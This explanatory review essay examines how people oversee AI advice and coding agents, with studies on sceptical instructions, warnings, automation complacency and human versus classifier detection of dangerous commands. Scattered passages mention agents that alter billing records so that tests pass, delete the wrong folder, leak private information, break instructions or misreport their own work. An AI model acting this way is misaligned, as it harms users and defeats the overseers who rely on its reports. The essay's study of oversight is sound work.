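| | Sensitivity 1, threshold 1.5 | Sensitivity 1, threshold 0.5 | Sensitivity 2, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 3.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 90) | 6.0 | 27.8 | 6.0 |

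An officer who lowers the threshold catches about four more errors and turns down about 22 more good recommendations. This is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as turning down a good recommendation. But this kind of wariness has the same effect as lower trust. The officer accepts fewer recommendations, both good and bad, so a single scale is enough to describe the change.

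Advocates of distrust hope for the result in the last column. The officer might achieve it by phoning employers to confirm salaries, since this check makes wrong recommendations look worse and right ones look better. By contrast, the developer who refused 20 of 100 commands after a warning refused a fifth of the harmful ones and a fifth of the harmless ones, which is a sensitivity of zero.

Researchers usually measure the criterion, c, from the midpoint between the two averages, so lowering the threshold took the officer's c from 1 to 0. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean, the officer rejects Φ(d′/2 − c) of the wrong recommendations and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the right ones. Researchers can calculate d′ and c from these two rejection rates.

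### The Paderborn experiments

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether telling people to be sceptical makes them better at using AI advice. They predicted that it would. Peters and Visser had already argued that users need healthy distrust.

The researchers, at Paderborn University in Germany, used two tasks. In one, people sorted coloured shapes into two types, using a rule about colour, curvature and proportions that they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces, objects, animals and landscapes were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers ran each task once in a laboratory and once online, for a total of four experiments, with 61 laboratory and 70 online participants.

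Everyone first judged 216 images alone. In a second session on another day, they judged 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had generated the advice so that they could control how often it was right. The advice had a 90 percent chance of being right for each of the first 72 images. Over the next 72, the chance dropped in steps to 75, 60 and then 45 percent, and for the last 72 it returned to 90 percent.

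Before the second session, the researchers told both groups that the AI had done very well in a validation test but might still make some errors, and that they should use it. They also told the sceptical group that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The instruction did not help. In the first three rows of the table, d′ measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, and the figures are changes from the session without advice.

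| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′, all advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Right advice rejected | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The overall gains of 0.85 and 0.89 have overlapping margins of error, so we can't tell which was larger. The sceptical group benefited less from right advice, by 0.13, and this difference was probably not due to chance. Wrong advice may have hurt them slightly less, by about 0.07, but that difference could easily have been zero.

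The rejection rates also show how well people distinguished wrong advice from right, which is the overseer's task. Pooling the answers within each group gives a sensitivity of 1.19 for the sceptical group and 1.17 for the neutral group, and a response criterion (c) of 0.45 and 0.49 respectively. For every 100 pieces of advice, about 20 of them wrong, the sceptical group caught 0.4 more errors than the neutral group and rejected 0.6 more pieces of good advice. Peters and Scharlau's own test of these rates favoured no difference between the groups.

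The results also differed across the four experiments. The sceptical group gained more than the neutral group in only one, the laboratory version of the shapes task, and gained less in the online version. With the real and fake pictures, the two groups' results overlapped heavily, though the sceptical group tended to gain slightly less in the laboratory version. Peters and Scharlau could find no pattern in these differences, and there may not be one, since each experiment had only about 30 people.

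The published counts raise a bigger concern about relying on human review. People were right about 66 percent of the time alone and 79 percent with advice, whichever instruction they had received. The advice itself was right 80 percent of the time, so someone who accepted all of it without looking at the images would have done as well as the average participant with advice.

People's own judgement affected their accuracy, but the gains and losses cancelled out. When the advice was 90 percent accurate, people had a d′ of about 2.0, or roughly 84 percent right answers. In the middle phase, when the advice was right only 60 percent of the time on average, their d′ was 1.3 to 1.4, or about 75 percent right. Second-guessing the advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 6 percentage points in the 90 percent phases and raised it by about 15 in the middle phase.

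### Trust fell, but behaviour recovered

Participants rated how much they trusted, distrusted and used the advice at five points in the second session. According to the results section, trust fell and distrust rose in the error phase, though not after the first drop in accuracy, from 90 to 75 percent. They changed only once accuracy had fallen to 60 and then 45 percent. The abstract and the signs of some published coefficients give the opposite directions, so this finding is less certain than the rejection counts.

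After the advice improved again, people's ratings of trust and distrust did not recover, but their performance returned to its earlier level and they reported using the advice as much as they had at the start. They apparently thought worse of the AI but still relied on it as much as before. Peters and Scharlau had expected that people who had seen many errors would be better at rejecting wrong advice afterwards, but they found no such improvement.

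People with more trust gained more from right advice and lost more from wrong advice, while people with more distrust gained and lost less. This is what one would expect if both attitudes mainly moved the criterion. Distrust was also weakly associated with better overall performance, but skill may cause the distrust, since people who are good at a task need advice less and notice more of its errors.

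The experiments can't show whether trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Participants' ratings of trust and distrust had a strong negative correlation, but each rating came from a single question, and participants may have answered the second by reversing their answer to the first.

### Why the instruction had so little effect

The instruction may never have made anyone distrustful. The sceptical group's ratings of trust and distrust did not clearly differ from the neutral group's. Both groups had been told that the AI was very good and that it could make mistakes, and the sceptical group received the extra sentences only once, before making more than 200 judgements. If so, the experiments are evidence against telling people to be sceptical, but they provide little evidence about the effects of real distrust.

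The instruction also gave people no way to check the advice they were told to distrust. A loan officer can phone an employer, and a developer can open a folder before approving its deletion, but the participants had only an image, a label and their intuition. When the advice contradicted the answer a person had given alone, the advice was right about two times in three. A person who responded to the instruction by relying on intuition more often would therefore usually have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

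The shapes task is a partial exception, because anyone who had worked out the rule could use it to check the advice. That difference from the pictures doesn't explain when the instruction helped, though. It helped with the shapes in the laboratory, but the online version of the same task gave the opposite result.

The scoring also gave people little reason to reject advice more readily. With two possible answers, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice each produce one wrong answer, and only a fifth of the advice was wrong. For overseers, the two errors often have very different consequences. If accepting a wrong answer had been 100 times as bad as rejecting a right one, a small shift towards rejection would have been an improvement, even if people had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that an instruction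 sharpens judgement than against caution.

### Warnings shown once and warnings on every answer

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, such as a line saying the system can make mistakes. They cite an experiment in which Metzger and colleagues (2024) told people about a chatbot's limitations before they used it and found no change in their attitudes to its answers.

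A more specific warning did a little better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They first showed some participants that slightly rotating or blurring a picture of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction. Seeing these examples affected how much people trusted individual predictions, compared with seeing none. But what people learned beforehand explained only about 5 percent of the variation in those trust ratings. The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, so it can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong predictions.

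*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), describes two further experiments. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes, and the warning did not change how they used the advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned people about AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. An employer who judges a warning by asking staff how much they trust the system could therefore conclude that it works even if AI errors still mislead them as much.

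People's own ratings of how much a warning influenced them are also unreliable. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, and its position on the page made no significant difference to their ratings. They gave an average of 3.1 out of 5 even for passages that had no disclaimer.

Warnings that people saw repeatedly produced more encouraging results. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment. For half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help, which was often misleading. Revising lowered the average mark by 0.14 out of 1 for students without the reminder and by 0.05 for those with it.

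If the reminder had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the students became better judges of advice. When most of the advice is bad, a student who ignores all of it will do well, so a lower threshold for rejecting advice can produce the same result as a higher sensitivity. The students who saw the reminder did write longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, and at least one of them challenged its answer. This may be an indirect sign of checking.

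*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment that can separate the two explanations, because about half of the advice was good. The experiment asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

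The table covers cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, people count as accepting the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last column is calculated from the two rejection rates.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Logic questions, reminder | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
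| Logic questions, highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Logic questions, implied answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Jars, plain advice | 39% | 20% | 0.56 |
| Jars, reminder | 47% | 26% | 0.57 |

With the jars, the reminder had almost the same effect as the loan officer's lower threshold. People rejected more advice, both right and wrong, and their sensitivity stayed the same. The reminder's effect on sensitivity was slightly larger under stricter and looser definitions of acceptance, but none of the gains in appropriate reliance on the jars was statistically significant.

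On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder rejected more wrong advice and, if anything, less right advice. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a warning alone can improve judgement. Highlighting led people to reject even more wrong advice, but also nearly half of the right advice. It would therefore look better than the reminder in an experiment that counted only the errors caught.

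I would not put much weight on a single result like this, and a reader shouldn't either.

Each person answered only two logic questions, and the gain was one of several comparisons, with a p-value of .04. The reminder may have helped because people could reread the passage and test the argument, whereas they couldn't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. But people who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so there is no direct sign that they checked more.

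These experiments do not establish that showing a warning constantly makes it work, because none of them compared the same warning shown once and shown throughout, and they differ in their tasks, participants and measures. A repeated warning may also lose its effect. Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants saw the reminder four times, while a developer might see such a reminder hundreds of times a week.

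The content of a warning may matter more than how often people see it. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. They contrast these warnings with work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in which people who were told where an AI tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. Such a description can raise sensitivity because it gives people something to look for. It may do so without making anyone more distrustful, in which case the improvement comes from knowledge and not from distrust as a separate attitude.

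### When distrust improves thinking

Work by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein may help explain why the results with AI advice differ from those in other settings, where psychologists have found benefits from distrust. In *Encoding Under Trust and Distrust* (2004), they found that distrust made ideas that conflict with a message come to mind more readily. In *The Value of Distrust* (2008), they found that this way of thinking helped when a problem called for an unusual approach, but that trusting people did better when the routine approach was right.

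In the Paderborn experiments, the routine approach was to accept the advice, which was right 80 percent of the time. If Schul, Mayo and Burnstein's account is correct, distrust should have hurt performance for most of the session and helped only in the error phase. The sceptical group had a slightly higher d′ in that phase, 1.4 against 1.3, but the margins of error overlap so much that this is hardly evidence of an advantage.

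Even a distrustful person would have had little to discover in the image task, because the researchers chose at random which advice would be wrong. The errors had no common cause, and the only sign of an error was a label that didn't fit the image. The wrong advice on the logic questions, however, came with an argument, and a person who looked for a flaw in it could find one.

Some failures of AI agents are more like the flawed argument, such as a test that passes only because the agent altered the billing records. The kind of distrust that Schul, Mayo and Burnstein studied should prompt a developer to look for another explanation of why the test passed. An experiment could test this by hiding a few such failures among routine repairs and measuring both the developers' distrust and which failures they caught.

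## Experiments on automation complacency

People in the experiments on AI advice had little to do except judge the advice, but most overseers have other work as well. Suppose the developer writes release notes while the agent repairs tests. After an hour without a mistake, another minute on the notes seems more useful than another minute watching the agent, so the developer checks on it less often. When the agent deletes the wrong folder, the developer is busy writing and isn't watching.

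Researchers mostly explain automation complacency as a shift of attention to other tasks when a system rarely fails. The developer can become complacent without believing that the agent is perfect, simply because the notes seem more pressing.

### Monitoring in a simulated cockpit

The first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures came from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

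For some people, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) was constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. Periodic drops in reliability may remind people that the routine needs watching.

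When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, so the failures were easy enough to see. Changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. This also counts against explaining complacency by trust alone, because people who neglected the routine only out of trust would be expected to neglect it even when they had nothing else to do.

Later studies tracked people's eyes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes one by Metzger and Parasuraman, in which people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. Two research teams tried moving that part to the middle of the screen in 1997, but it did not work. People can apparently attend to something else even when a display is in front of them.

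Watching for rare events also takes mental effort. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated such tasks as tedious but mentally demanding. Earlier research had attributed the decline in detections over a long watch to boredom and too little to do. A developer who stops watching the agent may be escaping effort as well as boredom.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people who use an imperfect decision aid overlook what it fails to mention or act on what it gets wrong. This fits the Paderborn experiments, where an instruction to be sceptical had almost no effect. They found that automation bias affects teams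 as well as individuals, so a company can't count on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed.

### Complacent compared with what?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone watching several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. To call a person complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the person looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in accident investigations, quotes their further objection that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

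An invented example shows how much the standard matters. An operator has other work and glances at an automated pump every T minutes. Each glance causes a loss of 1 unit, in work not done. The pump develops a fault once every 600 minutes on average, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed causes a loss of 12 units.

If the operator glances at the pump every T minutes, the glances add a loss of 1/T per minute. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, which adds a loss of 6T. Spread over 600 minutes, that is 0.01T per minute. The total loss per minute, 1/T + 0.01T, is lowest when T is 10. If the pump's faults were 100 times rarer, the total would be 1/T + 0.0001T, and the best interval would be 100 minutes.

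If an experimenter counts a fault as detected only when the operator notices it within five minutes, the ideal operator of the first pump will detect half of the faults, and the ideal operator of the second will detect 5 percent. Both are monitoring as they should, so a low detection rate is not enough to establish complacency, particularly with a very reliable system.

Researchers also sometimes disagree about what ideal monitoring is. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the pump example, the best way did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could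 have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. Their poor monitoring may have had some other cause, such as unfamiliarity with the simulation.

Aerossurance describes a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who would replace the label "complacency" with two questions: whether the person underestimated a risk, and whether the person saw the risk but accepted it. Before a near miss on a British railway in 2015, a team had walked back along a line in the morning while trains were running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. The team called this complacency. In Innes-Jones's terms, one safe walk had lowered their estimate of the risk.

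The two questions are also useful for overseers. A developer who thinks the agent would never delete a database needs information, while one who knows it might but has a deadline in an hour needs more time or a quicker way to check.

### Acting on an alarm and resting on its silence

Many overseers watch a system through alarms. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways of depending on them: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no precautions when it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one.

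A developer needs separate expectations for a scanner's alarms and its silence, because most of the alarms can be false even when nearly all the commands it passes are harmless. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 of an agent's commands, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful commands and 40 of the harmless ones. Only 8 of its 48 alarms, or one in six, are justified, but 950 of the 952 commands it doesn't flag are harmless.

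People do not adjust very well to how reliable warnings are. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task with a warning light that was informative for some of them and worthless for others. The students partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging.

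Compliance and reliance can differ without trust and distrust being on separate scales. A developer who investigates every alarm from a scanner, and also reads the commands that passed without one, seems to trust the scanner and be wary of it at once. But this behavior requires only two expectations, one about the scanner's alarms and one about its silences, which a defender of the single scale can treat as two domains of trust.

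The developer may be wary of the agent rather than the scanner. A scanner that misses two harmful commands is weak, but the agent deletes the folder. Someone who distrusts the agent can for that reason refuse to rely on the absence of a warning from the scanner, without being suspicious of the scanner itself.

An agent that asks permission before every command is like an alarm that is usually false. If 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful, 99 percent of the prompts are false alarms. In Meyer's terms, a developer who approves them without reading has stopped complying with the alarm. Prompting less often might restore compliance, but some harmful commands would then run without a prompt, and the developer could miss them.

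### Wanting help and being willing to watch

Merritt and colleagues tested whether people's general attitudes toward automation distinguish between using it and checking it. They asked 475 people online how much they agreed with ten statements about automation, most of which described being busy. Factor analysis sorted the statements into two groups.

Five statements were about wanting relief from work, such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other five were about monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two attitudes were only weakly correlated (.21 after correction for measurement error), so someone eager to hand work to a machine may or may not be willing to monitor it.

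The wording of the statements is a less likely explanation here than it was for the questionnaires on trust and distrust, because all five monitoring statements ended up in the same group even though three were against monitoring and two were in favour of it.

A general tendency to trust machines accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in wanting relief from work (a correlation of .56), but less than 3 percent of the variation in reluctance to monitor (.16). People also said how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, when they were very busy. Those who were more reluctant to monitor said they would do it less often (a correlation of −.38), but wanting relief from work had no clear relation to their answers.

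These figures measure what people expect of themselves. People may watch a real car more or less closely than an imaginary one, and some of the answers hint that they would watch it less closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 4.0 for the statement that people should pay attention to an automated aid's performance, but only 3.25 for the statement that they were likely to watch carefully for errors when busy.

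The two attitudes hardly conflict, which is encouraging for anyone who wants overseers to use a system and still check it. The results support the two-dimensional model less strongly. None of the ten statements mentions harm or suspicion, and a person can be willing to monitor out of duty, like the council employees who felt both trusting and vigilant. The questionnaire on trusting machines also included the statement "For the most part, I distrust machines" and counted agreement as low trust. Merritt and colleagues therefore could not test whether people with more distrust would monitor more than others with the same level of trust.

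Trust in a particular system may also matter more than a general tendency to trust. In a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, which Merritt and colleagues cite, people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively.

### Approving replies that gave away secrets

Oversight can also fail before a system has built up a good record. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 adults in the United States to each write one message or post for one of six invented situations. In one situation, a friend wanted help with a job opportunity, and the user had access to information about another candidate's traumatic experience.

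After writing their own reply, participants read one that a language-model agent had written from the same information. They then said whether they preferred their own reply or the agent's, or thought both were good. The researchers had picked agent replies that disclosed all of the sensitive information. They did not mention privacy until participants had chosen, and then asked them to rate how harmful each disclosure was.

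In their own replies, participants disclosed an average of 15.7 percent of the information that they later rated as harmful to share. But 48 percent of them preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. The average would have risen to 55.0 percent if all of this 48 percent had sent the agent's reply, and to 38.4 percent if only those who strictly preferred it had.

Most participants were wary of the agent before they saw its reply. Eighty-one percent expressed concerns unrelated to privacy about delegating such tasks, for example that the agent would make mistakes or would not sound like them. Only 15 percent mentioned privacy. Nearly two-thirds said they would rather review the agent's replies than let it send them automatically. When they then reviewed a reply, many judged it by its tone and wording, so their attention had moved to other qualities of the same text, much as a pilot's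 attention moves to other tasks.

This is a problem for the idea that distrust works as a general habit of looking for trouble. These people expected a different kind of trouble, and expecting it did not lead them to the leaks.

Only 85 participants, or 28 percent, rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Their median rating beforehand was "slightly trust", and it fell to "distrust" only after they had read the reply and the researchers had pointed out the privacy issues. For this group, distrust seems to have resulted from good oversight rather than caused it. But the ratings helped define the group, so the size of the fall is less informative.

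The experiment doesn't measure how often agents leak secrets, because it used only replies chosen for leaking them. Participants also rated the harm after the researchers had drawn attention to it, and some might not have minded the disclosures otherwise. On the other hand, writing a reply first probably made participants think harder about what to share. People who only review an agent's replies would skip that step, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that leaks could be worse in ordinary use.

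### One dangerous command among routine ones

A larger experiment closely resembled the developer's situation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve its commands. In "auto mode", a program called a classifier reviews them instead, sorting them into safe and risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two methods.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier then judged the same commands.

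| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Whatever led the classifier to miss those commands may also have made them look harmless to people.

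Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop would be expected if people pay less attention after repeated requests to approve harmless actions. But Anthropic does not report whether the timing was random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who tend to approve quickly.

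Even if the decline is real, it has two possible explanations in signal detection terms. Suppose testers rejected 3 percent of routine commands early in a session. If they still rejected 3 percent later, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from routine ones. If they later rejected only 0.5 percent, their sensitivity stayed the same and they had become more willing to approve commands. The published results don't include the rejection rate for routine commands, so they fit either explanation. They also don't include how many of the testers' routine commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier can reach a high catch rate by blocking too much.

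There are other reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as the catch rate of a typical developer. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed it. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, it is not clear that they were complacent, since careful reading took time and protected nothing they cared about. People with their own work at stake might catch more. But the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and people would presumably catch fewer subtle ones.

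Anthropic reports no measure of what the testers thought of the agent. Those who approved the command may have trusted the agent, distrusted it but stopped reading, or had no opinion of it. The experiment is strong evidence that a person in the loop can fail to provide much oversight, but it can't show whether more distrust would have helped.

The result affects whether it is worth checking System A, the invented coding agent whose errors cost an average of 5.38 per action. If each check costs 1, checking is worthwhile only if it catches more than 18.6 percent of the errors. A developer who caught 13.6 percent would save 0.73 per action, for a net loss of 0.27. At the detection rates for early and late in a session, the net loss would be 0.09 and 0.73 respectively. A classifier that caught 89 percent would save 4.79 per action and be well worth using even if it also cost 1 per action.

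Glancing at a prompt may cost less than a full check, and it would still be worthwhile at any cost below 0.73. The answer also depends heavily on how much damage an error does. If a severe error by System A cost more than about 7,000, rather than the 5,000 in the example, even a developer with a catch rate of 13.6 percent should check every action. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The arithmetic supports that advice, although a reviewer who did no better than the testers would miss about six out of seven dangerous commands.

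## What users of deployed AI agents approve, interrupt and reject

Records of real use show how overseers behave when their own work is at stake better than the experiment with paid testers does. Anthropic has published such records for Claude Code.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts about 20 percent of the time. Among people with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Users can also stop the agent while it is working. Those with around 10 sessions did so in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn is one request and the work that the agent does in response.)

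This resembles the "trust but verify" combination of high trust and high distrust. People who stop approving each command seem to expect good work, and people who interrupt more often seem to be watching for trouble. If trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale, one might expect people who hand over more to step in less. Anthropic attributes the automatic approval partly to trust that builds gradually. It attributes the interruptions to a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

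However, the study did not measure anyone's trust or distrust. It also reports averages for each level of experience, so different users could account for the two trends. Suppose 40 percent of experienced users always approve automatically and never interrupt, while the other 60 percent approve each command by hand and interrupt in 15 percent of turns. The averages would show 40 percent automatic approval and interruptions in 9 percent of turns, even though no user did both.

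Even if the same people use automatic approval and interrupt, it gives them more occasion to interrupt. Developers who have turned off the prompts can't reject a bad command in advance, so they have to interrupt to stop it. The shift to automatic approval could explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, only if people interrupted in about 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and 1 percent without it (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). If they interrupted three times as often with automatic approval, the shift would raise the average only from 5 to 6.4 percent. So it probably explains only part of the rise.

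Longer turns could account for much of the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical request set off about 5 actions when it came from a novice and about 12 when it came from an expert. Expertise here means expertise in the task, which is different from experience with Claude Code. If each action has a 1 percent chance of provoking an interruption, a turn of 5 actions has about a 5 percent chance of being interrupted and a turn of 9 actions has nearly a 9 percent chance, even if the user watches each action no more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

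Users who keep using Claude Code may also differ from those who stop. The February study covered only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If people who dislike handing over work tend to stop early, the share of users who approve actions automatically will rise with experience even if nobody changes their behaviour. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this problem in a March report on its chat product, where long-standing users also brought more demanding requests. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet.

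### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's own staff

Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction, so we would expect this decline if trust and distrust were a single attitude that responds to the quality of the agent's work. Complacency could also explain it, since people who stop checking the work also intervene less.

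The two results do not strictly conflict. One compares users with different amounts of experience, while the other follows a company over five months as the agent improved. They also seem to count different things. A typical session in the 400,000-session analysis had about four turns, so interrupting 9 percent of turns would mean only 0.36 interruptions per session. Either the employees had far longer sessions, or "interventions" included much more than interruptions.

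### Why people step in

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 percent the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7 percent the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5 percent the user had changed the requirements. Many interruptions therefore redirect or end work rather than catch an error. Suspicion that the agent was about to do damage was not among the common reasons.

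Developers describe their own reasons similarly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of various coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Asked to select their reasons for intervening, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51 percent said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34 percent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings, so the lower figure doesn't mean that developers ignore them. But because developers often intervene for reasons other than risk, the number of interruptions is a poor measure of wariness.

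Independent records suggest that interruptions don't necessarily increase as people hand over more work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent of their prompts. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the final code more than doubled.

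Both rates were also about the same in those sessions as in sessions where people wrote some or all of the code. Yet a code scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users can evidently object to an agent's work very often without catching its security flaws.

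*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included other agents, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though some of its 20,574 sessions came from an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* logs. The study used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a user pushed back. In 38 percent the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27 percent it had misread the request, and in 23 percent it had misreported its own work. (An episode could have more than one label.) About 90 percent made extra work for the user or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That figure is rough, because the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64 percent of test cases. The study also left out every failure that no user objected to, which would probably include an altered billing record.

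All of these records come from software, where a developer can run the code and undo many mistakes. In medicine, checking an agent's conclusion may take as much expertise as reaching it, so Anthropic expects any shift from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them to be slower or take a different form there. A doctor also can't interrupt a treatment that a patient has already received.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

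In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of its plans. A plan describes the work the agent intends to do, and the agent can present it for approval before starting. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93 percent approval rate for prompts.

Because most commands are harmless, even a careful user can have a high approval rate. If 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful, a user who approves 97 percent rejects 30, which could include all of the harmful ones or none. The testers caught only a small share of the harmful commands, which suggests that many users may also miss most of them.

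Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had given standing permission for some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed programs in languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can delete files too. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a standing permission, so users with very broad permissions could make up between about a quarter and a half of the total. At some point, 62 percent of users had bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

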